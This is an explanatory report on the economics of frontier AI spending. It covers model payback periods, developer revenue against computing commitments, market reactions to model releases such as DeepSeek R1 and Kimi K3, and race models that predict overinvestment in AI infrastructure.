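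A model version has little time to recover its development cost. Zhang and colleagues estimate that if the market grows between 2.7- and 4.5-fold a year, a version's lifetime sales are worth 53 to 65 percent of its annualized revenue one month after launch. If 60 cents of each dollar remain after the cost of serving customers, the version needs annualized revenue of 2.6 to 3.1 times its development cost by the end of that month to break even. For a $500 million training run, that is $1.3 billion to $1.6 billion.

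OpenRouter's customers switch models more easily than most, so these estimates are probably too pessimistic for sales to large companies, which have to test a new model before they change. The estimates may be too optimistic for consumer apps like ChatGPT, because the developer usually moves everyone to the new model on the day of release.

Chips last longer, but perhaps not the five to six years their owners assume. Amazon cut the expected life of some of its servers to five years in 2025, citing the pace of progress in AI. A five-year-old chip still works, but it has to compete with newer ones. If chips become 30 percent more cost-effective every year, as they have in the past, the rent on an old chip has to fall by 23 percent a year to stay competitive. The chip would earn 46 percent of its original rent after three years and 27 percent after five.

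Falling rents make the early years of a campus much more important. On these assumptions, the campus would have to earn about $15 billion in its first year, falling to $5 billion in its fifth, to match the five-year total from a steady $9.5 billion a year. A six-month delay in finding tenants would then cost far more than a tenth of that total. Rental prices rose in 2026, which helped owners, and while chips remain scarce, even old ones can earn more than this calculation implies.

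### Whether Epoch AI's revenue sign has appeared

In 2024, Epoch AI suggested that if a model like GPT-5 earned over $20 billion within a year of its release, investors could take it as a sign in favor of further spending. This is hard to check because developers rarely publish revenue by model. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and OpenAI's revenue from all its products that year was $13 billion, so GPT-5 would have had to earn most of the $20 billion in 2026, when newer versions were already replacing it.

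The closest public figure to revenue by model comes from Anthropic's first filing. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80 percent of the company's revenue came from models no more than six months old. If that share held through the second and third quarters, these models earned about $23 billion in half a year. But several models contributed to that total, and Anthropic hasn't said how much each one earned.

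Based on Zhang and colleagues' results, a single model version would need to reach annualized revenue of roughly $31 billion to $38 billion within a month of launch to bring in $20 billion over its life. That is 40 to 50 percent of Anthropic's estimated total in October. A very popular flagship model could conceivably manage it, but there is no public evidence that one has.

The sign has appeared for a generation of models from one developer but has not been confirmed for any single model. The generation is the more useful unit for deciding on the next cluster, because developers release several versions from the same research and customers move between them. The $20 billion threshold is also modest, since it would pay for only about a year of one gigawatt of computing capacity and the other costs of the developer using it. OpenAI's sales are running at well over twice that level, and the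 company is still losing money.

### Profitable models at a company that loses money

Large losses don't by themselves show that the models are bad investments. Suppose each new model costs four times as much as the last one and, in the year after its training, earns twice what it cost, after the expense of serving customers:

| Year | Earned from the previous model | Spent on the next model | Company's result |
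|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | $1 billion | −$1 billion |
| 2 | $2 billion | $4 billion | −$2 billion |
| 3 | $8 billion | $16 billion | −$8 billion |
| 4 | $32 billion | $64 billion | −$32 billion |

Each model earns twice what it cost, but the company's losses keep growing because each model costs four times as much as the one before. If the company spent $16 billion again in year 4 instead of $64 billion, it would make a profit of $16 billion, so on this view the losses come from choosing to keep expanding.

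In the example, the first three models make a combined profit of $21 billion. If the fourth earns nothing, the company loses $64 billion, about three times that profit. A record of profitable models is therefore reassuring only if the next and most expensive one does about as well.

Zhang and colleagues' data allow a rough test of whether models earn back their cost. They divided each developer's reported revenue among its model versions according to sales on OpenRouter. For the ten versions with an estimate of the final training run's cost, lifetime revenue, with a 60 percent margin after serving costs, was 0.1 to 28 times that cost, with a median of 2.6. The typical model did better than the ones in the table, but at least one lost most of the money spent on it. Most of the cost estimates are low-confidence, and OpenRouter's customers may prefer different models from the people who pay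 for ChatGPT.

More importantly, the calculation leaves out research computing, which in 2025 cost OpenAI and Anthropic each more than ten times as much as their final runs. If every version had to cover ten times the cost of its final run, the median return would fall from 2.6 to 0.26.

Charging all research to one version would be too strict, because some research benefits later models. Zhang and colleagues find that when a developer's new release puts it ahead of its competitors, the lead shrinks by 39 to 50 percent a year, far more slowly than the version's own sales fall. Whether a version breaks even depends on how much of the research it has to cover, and no developer publishes how it divides research costs among versions. If research computing costs ten times as much as the final run, the median version breaks even when it covers about a quarter of the research computing. If it has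 to cover more, it loses money, even before researchers' pay is counted.

Zhang and colleagues also made the calculation for whole companies. From each developer's 2025 revenue, they subtracted the cost of the computing used to serve users and the year's estimated loss in the value of its models. OpenAI fell short by $0.6 billion to $3.2 billion and Anthropic by $0.2 billion to $1.6 billion, depending on how much of the research had lasting value. Excluding the cost of computing for free users makes OpenAI's result positive, but some of those users become paying customers, and others see the ads OpenAI has started to sell.

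Anthropic's 2026 accounts are better evidence than any of these estimates. In the second quarter, the company made an operating profit after paying for all its computing, including research and the training of future models. This is stronger than the claim that each model would be profitable on its own. OpenAI has not made such a profit, so its supporters still have to rely on the weaker claim.

### Whether revenue can keep up with spending

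The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of diminishing economic returns, where each further dollar of spending might bring in less than the one before. By contrast, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* suggests that developers' revenue could match the growth in spending on AI computing if it kept growing about threefold a year. At that rate, revenue would grow much faster than the price of the leading clusters and just keep up with OpenAI's total computing budget, but it would fall behind Anthropic's, which has been growing fourfold a year.

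Anthropic's last two quarters fit the warning better. Between the first and second quarters, its revenue rose by a little over $3 for each extra dollar spent on computing. Between the second and third, it rose by only $1.25. Some of the drop came from the high price of short-term contracts. Neither Sacra nor Nolan repeats a figure from the filing for how much more these cost than long-term ones. If the difference was 50 percent, revenue would have risen by about $2 per extra dollar at long-term prices, still a clear decline. But one quarter is a short test, and heavy training can make a quarter look worse than it is because computing for future models brings in no revenue until those models go on sale.

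Falling prices can also diminish returns. Anthropic said lower prices on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Growth in usage more than made up for this. If that growth slowed while prices kept falling, revenue could stall even as customers got more work out of the models.

How fast revenue has to grow depends on how much developers have committed to spend. By November, Anthropic had commitments of about $895 billion, mostly for computing. It expects to incur about $448 billion of that before 2031, an average of about $105 billion a year. If its mix of costs stayed the same as in the third quarter, Anthropic would need average sales of roughly $165 billion to $190 billion a year. *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) likewise concludes that annual revenue has to reach hundreds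 of billions of dollars.

Sales in the third quarter were running at $68 billion a year, so they would have to grow to about two and a half times that. If sales tripled each year, Anthropic would get there in less than a year. Sacra's estimates suggest somewhat slower growth of about 2.3-fold a year, with annualized revenue rising from $65 billion in July to $80 billion in October. If revenue kept growing at that pace and the computing bill grew fourfold, revenue per dollar of computing would fall from $1.72 to about $1 within a year.

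Anthropic can avoid that. Its commitments for the twelve months after September come to $70 billion, or about 1.8 times its annualized computing costs in the third quarter. If it spent no more than that, revenue could grow 2.3-fold and the ratio would improve. The risk comes later, because its customers haven't made commitments of similar length. Contracts covered only $13.8 billion of future revenue at the end of September, and 79 percent of sales came from customers who pay by usage and can cut back at any time.

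There is also a limit to how long revenue can triple each year. The two developers together had annualized revenue of about $130 billion in October, or $150 billion if OpenAI's partner sales are counted the way Anthropic counts its own. Another four years of threefold growth would multiply that by 81, to more than $10 trillion. An earlier calculation estimated that automating half of all remote work would bring in around $1 trillion a year, and at this rate the two developers would reach that level in less than two years. Even if that estimate is several times too low, revenue could keep tripling until 2030 only if AI took over far more than half of remote work or customers paid much more for it than the calculation assumes.

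A $200 billion cluster would require less growth than that. With the same mix of equipment and buildings as the one-gigawatt campus, it would need about $77 billion to $87 billion of sales a year. Anthropic's sales were already running at about that rate in October, but they have to pay for existing computing. One more doubling of revenue would be enough, provided that the extra sales lasted until they had covered the cluster's cost.

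OpenAI's flat revenue in the autumn shows how quickly such a projection can go wrong. Threefold annual growth is about 20 percent every two months, which would have taken OpenAI from $50 billion to $60 billion by the end of November. The company had apparently planned for slightly more. But two months are too short to establish a new trend, especially after revenue grew by 50 percent between the second and third quarters.

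Williams raises the possibility that demand for products like Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, is nearing saturation. If so, growth should slow at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and the owners of new campuses would struggle to find other tenants. So far the two developers have diverged. Anthropic's annualized revenue was still rising in October, and its willingness to pay extra for short-term computing suggests that it needed more chips than it had. Forlini reports that Google's newest model was also gaining customers. OpenAI's stall therefore looks more like lost market share than weak demand overall, and a campus owner can survive that by renting to whichever developer is gaining.

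## How financial markets react to new models

Revenue from a new model takes months to appear in a developer's accounts, but share and bond prices can change within hours of its release. Those prices depend on the expectations of investors, some of whom will decide whether to pay for the next cluster. Economists have therefore studied how prices change around release dates.

### What an event study measures

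An event study compares how an asset's price changed around an event with how it would probably have changed otherwise. The difference is called the abnormal return. One common method estimates it from the stock's usual relationship with the whole market:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Here b is how far the stock usually moves when the market moves by 1 percent, and a is its average return when the market stays still. Investors sold technology shares on January 27, 2025, a week after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, reports that Nvidia's shares fell 17.0 percent, while the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell 1.5 percent. Assuming that Nvidia normally moves twice as much as the index and that a is close to zero, its expected return was −3 percent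 and its abnormal return −14 percent. This estimate is slightly off because Nvidia is so large that its own fall pulled the index down.

Prices respond only to surprises. Suppose a developer's shares will be worth $110 if its new model succeeds and $100 if it fails. If investors think success is 70 percent likely, the shares trade at $107 before the release. Success then raises the price by only 2.8 percent, while failure lowers it by 6.5 percent. A flat share price after a release may just mean that the model is about as good as investors expected.

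Other news on the same days also moves prices. Unrelated news tends to average out over many events, but not over one or two. A longer window captures leaks and slow reactions but also more unrelated news. At best, an event study shows what investors came to believe, which may be wrong.

### Government bonds around 30 releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025; results updated July 2026) studies American government bonds. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer gets by holding it until it matures, so yields fall when prices rise. Share prices depend both on expected profits and on how much investors value future money compared with money today. A government bond's payments are nearly certain, so its price depends mostly on how much investors value future money.

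The sample has 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Around these dates, bond yields at some maturities fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average and stayed lower for about six weeks. A fall of 0.1 points raises the price of a ten-year bond that pays everything at the end by about 1 percent. Yields typically began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models.

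Andrews and Farboodi then separated good news from bad using forecasts from Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. The site's median date for the arrival of general AI moved earlier at the time of 17 of the releases and later at the time of the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the releases where the date moved earlier.

The paper tests in two ways whether chance could explain this. The first test repeats the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. The second keeps the real dates but shifts the bond data by up to 199 trading days in either direction. The table shows how likely a change as large as the real one would be if releases had no effect, corrected for the number of bonds tested.

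| Releases | Random dates, ±15 trading days | Random dates, ±30 days | Shifted data, ±15 days | Shifted data, ±30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.9% | 13.2% | 8.0% | 15.0% |
| Forecast moved earlier | 0.7% | 4.0% | 3.0% | 12.0% |
| Forecast moved later | 97.6% | 74.4% | 100% | 100% |

Economists usually look for a p-value below 5 percent. The evidence is fairly strong for good news in the shorter window and weaker elsewhere. The headline fall of over 0.1 points comes from the longer window, where the results for all releases together could easily be due to chance.

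The releases are also so close together that their windows overlap. Thirty windows of 61 trading days add up to more than 1,800 days, but the period has only about 800, so a typical day falls within at least two windows, and a typical day in 2025 falls within nearly four. Andrews and Farboodi use a regression to separate the overlapping effects, but it can fully separate them only if every release in a group has the same effect.

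Researchers have found no clear effect of model releases on the S&P 500 or Nvidia's shares. This is surprising if releases change what investors believe about AI, but an effect could be hard to detect because share prices are noisier than bond yields and good news for one AI company can be bad for another.

Andrews and Farboodi found similar falls in the yields of bonds from financially strong companies, but the direct effect on anyone financing a cluster is small. A developer that borrowed the full $200 billion for a cluster at a rate 0.1 percentage points lower would save $200 million a year, while writing off the cluster over five years would cost $40 billion a year. The result matters more as a clue to whether investors expect AI to change the whole economy.

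### Why theory predicts that yields should rise

In a basic economic model, the interest rate after inflation is:

r = ρ + δ + γ × g − u

Here ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption and γ is how strongly people prefer to spread consumption evenly over time. The term δ is the yearly chance of an event after which money no longer matters, because AI has either killed everyone or made everything abundant. The last term, u, accounts for the extra saving people do when the future is uncertain.

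If γ is 2, an extra percentage point of expected growth raises the interest rate by 2 percentage points, because people who expect to be richer later have less reason to save now. A greater chance of extinction or abundance raises it too. Good news about AI should therefore push yields up, but they fell.

Taken literally, the model implies that the average release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered δ by 0.098 points. Either would have the same effect on the interest rate, since 2 × 0.049 = 0.098. Over 30 releases, the fall in expected growth adds up to about 1.5 points a year. Rapid AI progress is unlikely to have made investors that much more pessimistic about growth. Greater uncertainty is a natural alternative explanation, but Andrews and Farboodi estimate that it explains very little.

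Other economists have suggested several explanations that don't require lower growth. People who hold government bonds may own few AI shares and expect AI to reduce their wages, so they save more even if the economy as a whole grows faster. Or the gains may go mainly to wealthy households, which save a large share of them and bid up the price of safe bonds. Faster growth could also improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. The evidence for this explanation is weak, because the price of insurance against an American government default showed no clear change around the releases.

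Borrowing for data centers should have the opposite effect. If companies respond to a good model by building more, they compete for loans and push interest rates up. Either something else outweighed this effect, or investors didn't expect the new models to lead to much extra borrowing.

None of these explanations accounts for why yields did not rise after disappointing releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that those releases may not have been bad news overall. In a separate Metaculus forecast, the probability of human-level AI arriving before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the 13 "bad" releases and 1.3 points around the 17 good ones.

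### The opposite result for open-weight models

Nearly all the models in that sample are closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights secret, whereas anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, studied 47 models, 23 of them open. Over the 15 trading days on either side of a release, yields on 30-year government bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around releases of closed models and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around releases of open ones. The change was close to zero when both groups were combined.

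Open models tend to be weaker, and many come from China, but Björkegren found that neither fact explained the difference. He also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that moved it later, which is hard to reconcile with Andrews and Farboodi's main result. The two samples differ, but they include few releases and overlap heavily, so chance could account for part of either pattern.

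One of Björkegren's possible explanations for the rise in yields is that companies might borrow to invest in AI, because open models let many more of them adapt and run it themselves. He has no direct evidence of such borrowing.

### Which shares gain

Stock market studies mostly compare companies with one another. *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) ranks companies by how many of their workers' tasks AI could affect. A portfolio that bought shares in the most exposed companies and bet against the least exposed gained 5 percent in the two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

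*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) estimated companies' exposure to AI from how closely each American stock had followed the growth of AI use on OpenRouter over the previous 13 weeks. Around 29 releases by leading developers, the stocks of the most exposed fifth of companies outperformed those of the least exposed fifth by 1.7 percent over about five trading days. After adjustment for other factors that affect returns, the gap was 0.9 percent and only marginally significant. The response to 36 releases by other developers was weaker.

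The exposed companies also did better in weeks without a leading release, when their lead averaged 0.34 percent, compared with 0.60 percent a week over the whole sample. An event study would miss the gain in those weeks, whether it came from investors gradually learning about AI or from something unrelated.

Exposed companies are not necessarily AI companies. The most exposed firm in the S&P 500 was AppLovin, which sells advertising software, while the chipmaker AMD was among the most negatively exposed. A gain for this portfolio is therefore weak evidence of whether investors want more data centers. New AI products can also hurt companies that sell competing services. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) reports that when news in February 2026 suggested AI could speed up software modernization, shares fell most at the service companies whose revenue this threatened.

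### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Two Chinese models caused much larger moves. DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, with free weights and results close to those of OpenAI's o1 in math and science. Its price per token was about 1/27 that of o1-preview. According to Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, DeepSeek reported computing costs of about $5.6 million for the base model and $0.3 million for reinforcement learning, compared with an outside estimate of $79 million for GPT-4. The $5.6 million excluded earlier research and experiments, and analysts later doubted DeepSeek's claims.

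Investors took a week to react. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) recounts that by January 27, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's American app store, and Nvidia lost about $590 billion in market value. Fortune (2025) quoted a banker who warned that cheaper models could derail the investment case for the whole AI supply chain. The next day, *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff* (Confino, 2025) reported that some on Wall Street thought the reaction was overdone.

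Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. It ranked third on an index of AI capabilities, and this time investors reacted at once. Taboga compares the two episodes:

| Change in price | DeepSeek R1, January 24–27, 2025 | Kimi K3, July 15–17, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| US semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
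| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not listed | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | Not listed | −17.1% |

The broad indexes fell by almost the same amount after R1 and K3, but different companies lost the most. Subtracting the return of the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, from a stock's return gives a rough abnormal return. Nvidia did 14 percentage points worse than the index after R1 but only 1.5 points worse after K3.

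### Bad news for chipmakers or for rival developers

Taboga's explanation is that investors learned different things from the two models. R1 seemed to show that a leading model needed much less computing than they had thought. If customers wanted the same amount of work from AI, they would need fewer chips, so forecasts of Nvidia's sales looked too high. But companies that use AI would pay less for it.

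Other evidence on R1 fits this account. *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025) found that American companies likely to use generative AI gained 1.2 percent relative to other companies between January 21 and 28. AI providers and their hardware suppliers had an abnormal return of −4.6 percent. The likely users gained about $200 billion in total, roughly a third of what Nvidia alone lost.

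K3 didn't offer a comparable saving. Its price per token was about half that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it used many tokens. Running a standard set of tests cost $2,437 with K3, $3,443 with GPT-5.6 Sol and only $640 with xAI's Grok 4.5. Investors learned that one more company could sell a model close to the best at roughly the going price.

A new competitor mainly hurts other sellers. If four developers share a $100 billion market equally and a fifth takes an equal share, sales at each of the original four fall from $25 billion to $20 billion. The total work stays the same, and so does the number of chips needed if the new model is as efficient as the others. Zhipu and MiniMax were especially vulnerable because they sold similar models and had no other large, established business. Alibaba and Tencent also develop open-weight models, but they have many other sources of income, and their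 shares fell by only about 1 percent.

Many investors still saw K3 as a threat to chip spending. *US stock futures, Asian markets down on concerns over Chinese AI advances* (2026) reports falls of more than 6 percent in the South Korean and Taiwanese markets and links them to fears for the AI spending boom. By contrast, shares in the Chinese chipmaker SMIC rose as much as 5.4 percent the following Monday. *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026) attributes this to hopes that competition among developers would increase infrastructure spending.

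Taboga describes the falls but doesn't claim that the models caused them. Companies were reporting earnings during both episodes. In July 2026, investors were also reassessing chip shares generally, and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026), a summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report, says that a semiconductor index lost about 10 percent over the whole week. If this is the index Taboga used, it had already fallen about 4.5 percent before the period he measured.

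The choice of dates matters for Zhipu too. According to TechWeb's *智谱跌超28% MiniMax跌超15%* (2026), Zhipu's shares fell 28.5 percent on July 17. Taboga's figure of 35.1 percent implies that they also fell about 9 percent the day before. Taboga dates K3's release to July 16, but some news reports put it on July 17, so part of the earlier fall may have come before investors knew about the model.

Estimates for companies that were not yet listed are even less reliable. One analyst said K3 had reduced the estimated valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic by $314 billion. Futures tied to their expected share prices fell by only 5.0 and 1.8 percent in Taboga's window. Even a 5 percent fall in both would amount to $314 billion only if the companies were together worth more than $6 trillion, so the figures must cover different periods or at least one must be wrong.

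### Whether the price moves changed spending

The large cloud companies didn't make large cuts to their spending after R1. By Van Nieuwerburgh's count, capital expenditure at the five largest passed $400 billion that year and was on track to roughly double in 2026. Yearly totals can't show whether any company changed its plans in the weeks after the sell-off, and spending might have grown even more without R1. One likely reason there was no large cut is that the companies whose shares fell most were not the ones deciding how much to spend. Nvidia's lower share price took no money away from the companies that buy its chips, and Amazon's and Meta's shares rose slightly. A company that can pay for data centers from its profits also doesn't need to sell shares at a lower price.

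Spending plans can also move share prices. InternetUA reports that American technology shares recovered after OpenAI, Anthropic and others announced investments worth billions of dollars. If investors are reacting to these plans, a rising share price is poor independent evidence that the spending is wise.

Share prices matter more to a developer that needs outside money. If a company worth $100 billion raises $10 billion by selling new shares, the new investors will own 10 ÷ 110, or about 9 percent of it. If its value first falls by 35 percent, as Zhipu's did, they will own 10 ÷ 75, or about 13 percent. The developer can still raise the money, but its existing owners give up a stake nearly 1.5 times as large. A brief fall may only delay the sale, but a long one, like the decline in AI shares in autumn 2026, is harder to wait out.

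K3 doesn't seem to have reduced spending at the leading developers either. Anthropic's computing costs rose by about 75% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, when K3 was released. Much of that spending probably reflected earlier decisions and customers' existing demand.

### Why cheaper models can increase demand for computing

When a technology uses a resource more efficiently, people sometimes use more of that resource in total. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. Whether it happens with AI depends on how strongly customers respond to lower prices.

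Suppose a new method cuts the computing needed per task to a tenth, and the price per task falls to a tenth. Let ε be the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly use responds to price. The number of tasks rises by a factor of 10^ε, and total computing changes by a factor of 10^ε ÷ 10.

| Elasticity (ε) | Number of tasks | Total computing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | 0.32 times as much |
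| 1 | 10 times as many | The same |
| 1.5 | 32 times as many | 3.2 times as much |

Investors who sold Nvidia shares after R1 were in effect betting on an elasticity below 1, or expecting new uses to take a long time to appear. Demand for computing grew instead. Taboga reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Weekly use on OpenRouter rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. The market share of closed models from the four leading American developers fell from 64 to 23 percent, but use of them, measured in tokens, still grew nearly 40-fold.

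Taboga calls this the Jevons paradox in practice. The figures show that cheaper models didn't reduce total demand, but they don't prove that lower prices caused the growth. Models became much more capable over the same period, and customers would have wanted more of them even at the old prices. Borri and colleagues found that requests in which a model used outside tools grew from almost nothing in 2024 to about half of all tokens on OpenRouter by April 2026. Such requests can take many more tokens per task. Tokens are also an imperfect measure of computing, because a small model needs far less computing per token than a large one.

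Even a developer that gives its weights away needs chips to serve its own customers. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers within days of releasing K3 because it didn't have enough computing power to serve them.

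## Competition as a reason not to wait for results

In the worked example, the developer did best by first training a $10 billion intermediate model and building the $100 billion cluster only if the results were good. That plan was worth $48 billion, compared with $20 billion for building the cluster immediately. But the $48 billion value depended on the $400 billion prize still being available after the wait.

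Suppose a rival builds in the meantime, leaving only $200 billion. After a good signal, the cluster still has a 63 percent chance of success and is still worth building, but the expected profit falls from $153 billion to about $26.3 billion. The staged plan is then worth:

0.38 × $26.3 billion − $10 billion ≈ $0

Building immediately is still worth $20 billion, so the developer should commit before the evidence arrives. Waiting is the worse plan if the developer loses more than about 29 percent of the prize by doing so.

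### A race that leaves both developers worse off

The rival faces the same choice. Suppose the market is worth $800 billion if the technology succeeds. Two developers that build at the same time get $400 billion each, but if only one waits for results, the other takes $600 billion. Each developer's expected profit is then:

| | Rival builds at once | Rival waits for results |
|---|---|---|
| Developer builds at once | $20 billion | $80 billion |
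| Developer waits for results | $0 | $48 billion |

Each expects to make more by building at once, whatever its rival does, so both build, and each expects to make $20 billion. If both waited, they would see the same signal and expect to make $48 billion each, but neither can bring that about alone, and an agreement to wait would be hard to enforce.

This argument depends on a head start being worth a lot. A developer could also skip the intermediate model and wait to see whether its rival's cluster succeeds. If it could then build its own and still earn $200 billion, following would be worth 0.3 × ($200 billion − $100 billion), or $30 billion, which is more than building at once. Following is no longer the better plan if starting late reduces those earnings to less than about $167 billion.

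Some models of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work, reach more extreme results. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) finds that when the winner takes everything, rational developers may deploy a system early even though its expected value is negative after allowing for risk. In this model, even a serious accident doesn't slow the race, because the prize for winning is unchanged. Waiting becomes valuable again only if developers bear more of the losses from a catastrophe. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that once enough firms compete, they race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value.

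### How a contest leads to too much investment

*The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, models the whole AI industry as a race. In the model, firms compete for a few dominant positions. They choose how much to invest and how early to commit, and they pay partly with debt and with stakes in one another. If AI then turns out less productive than they hoped, revenue falls short and the boom can turn into a bust.

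A textbook contest, much simpler than the BIS model and with invented numbers, shows why firms invest too much. Suppose that capacity costing K trillion dollars earns the industry 2√K trillion in revenue over its life, so each addition earns less than the one before. Each firm's share of revenue equals its share of capacity. The industry's total profit is highest when it invests $1 trillion and earns $2 trillion in revenue, because one more dollar of capacity would then add only a dollar of revenue.

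But if five equal firms own that capacity, a firm that adds another dollar of it gets $1.80, including 80 cents taken from its rivals' sales. All five have the same incentive, so they keep building until an extra dollar earns each only a dollar. With n firms, total investment is (2 − 1/n)² trillion dollars.

| Firms | Investment | Revenue | Profit | Profit if revenue halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
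| 1 | $1.00 trillion | $2.00 trillion | $1.00 trillion | $0 |
| 2 | $2.25 trillion | $3.00 trillion | $0.75 trillion | −$0.75 trillion |
| 5 | $3.24 trillion | $3.60 trillion | $0.36 trillion | −$1.44 trillion |

The last column assumes that firms learn about the lower revenue only after they have built. The more they have invested, the more they lose, which is also a main result of the BIS paper.

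A winner-take-most market makes this worse. If a firm's share grew slightly faster than its capacity (in proportion to capacity raised to the power of 1.1), five firms would invest $3.84 trillion and their combined profit would shrink to $0.08 trillion. In the BIS model, firms also commit early to gain a head start, so they have more money at stake when they find out how productive AI is.

### How debt makes a bust worse

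Suppose a firm owns $100 billion of AI equipment and a slump halves its resale value. If the firm paid in cash, it can keep the machines running and wait for demand to recover, but if it borrowed $60 billion, it now owes more than the equipment would sell for, and its lenders may force a sale. The likely buyers are other AI companies, which are probably short of money too, so the price falls further and weakens other firms that borrowed. Economists call this a fire sale. In *The AI investment race*, losses from fire sales grow with debt, and one firm's failure can spread to others that hold stakes in it or depend on its purchases.

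The damage could also reach companies outside the competition. Axios' *The AI boom's historical warning* (2026) describes engineering firms and data center developers that borrowed to expand and could struggle to repay if the hyperscalers cut their spending.

The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* uses the contest model to compare two outcomes for total AI capital expenditure of $2 trillion to $4.5 trillion between 2025 and 2030. In the first, AI brings in all the revenue firms expected. In the second, its productivity is half what they expected and some financing deals unravel. The industry's surplus shrinks as firms spend more, and it could turn negative in the second outcome.

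### Where the 1.5 comes from

Rungcharoenkitkul calibrated the model to company accounts and disclosed deals. In what the paper calls a conservative baseline, firms invest about 1.5 times as much as would be best for society. Where demand is less elastic, they invest around three times as much. If those ratios applied to the roughly $800 billion that the five largest hyperscalers are spending in 2026, about $270 billion of it would be excess in the first case and about $530 billion in the second.

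The more elastic demand is, the more a firm's extra capacity serves new uses attracted by lower prices instead of taking customers from rivals. In the textbook contest above, which corresponds to a price elasticity of 2, the five firms invest 3.2 times the amount that would maximize their joint profit. The ratio falls to 2.6 at an elasticity of 4 and rises to 5.1 at 1.33. The growth in AI use after DeepSeek R1 is only weak evidence that demand is elastic.

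The assumption that only a few firms will win is more doubtful. The Austrian international affairs institute oiip observes that open-source models have consistently caught up with the frontier within months, although it still sees the contest between the United States and China as winner-takes-all. Developers' leads also shrink quickly in the OpenRouter data. If leads are that short, a developer risks less by starting late, but it may also have to spend heavily just to keep up.

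The calibration also draws on earlier technology booms. The BIS compares AI with American canals in the 1830s, British railways in the 1840s, electrification in the 1920s and the dotcom boom. All four ended in recessions, so they can't show how often a boom ends well. Rungcharoenkitkul accepts that demand for AI is potentially vast and could justify a large expansion, according to PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Debt Could Turn Boom to Bust*. But the BIS paper finds that AI investment, relative to its level before the boom, is on track to outgrow every earlier episode after only three years.

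### What executives say about their spending

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave the clearest statement of the competitive motive on the *Access* podcast in September 2025. He said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that the bigger risk was building too slowly and being out of position when superintelligence arrived. Youssef Squali, an analyst at the investment bank Truist, thought all the large companies felt this way. In *Big Tech Is Spending More Than Ever on AI* (2025), he attributed their spending to "fear of missing out" on the advantage of reaching AGI first, and called it the right strategy.

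On earnings calls, executives talk more about customers than about competitors. *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai Says AI Capacity Is What 'Keeps Us Up'* (Gairola, 2026) reports that when an analyst asked Alphabet's leaders in February 2026 what worried them most, Pichai named a lack of computing capacity. Alphabet planned to spend $175 billion to $185 billion that year (Fortune, 2026). Its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said that demand from customers and from within the company was a reason to free up more capital, according to Futuriom's *Can Google Keep Its Balance with Gigantic Capex?* (2026). In April, Pichai told investors that the number of Alphabet's deals worth $100 million to $1 billion had doubled in a year. On the same day, Meta raised its own spending plan to between $125 billion and $145 billion, Fortune reported.

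If executives are right about demand, their companies would want to build even without rivals. But investors want to hear that demand is strong, so an executive who mainly feared falling behind might say the same thing. Some of the demand also comes from AI developers that the hyperscalers help finance.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave a different reason in October 2025, saying that the efficiency and "fungibility" of Microsoft's computing fleet gave the company confidence to invest (Tech Brew, 2025). Fungible capacity can switch from one use to another, so it keeps some value even if an AI product disappoints. In the example with a rival, if a failed cluster is still worth $40 billion to its owner in other uses, building at once is worth $48 billion and the staged plan about $6 billion. Reusable capacity therefore strengthens the case for moving early. It also makes a bust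 less costly than in the BIS model, where the hardware is specialized, at least while the owner's other businesses need the chips.

Shareholders have been less patient than executives. In July 2026, Alphabet reported that cloud revenue grew 82 percent and raised its spending plan to $195–205 billion. Alphabet's shares fell 7 percent that Thursday (Capital Brief, 2026). A company that keeps spending despite a fall like this may know more about future demand than its shareholders do, or it may be caught in the kind of race the BIS describes.

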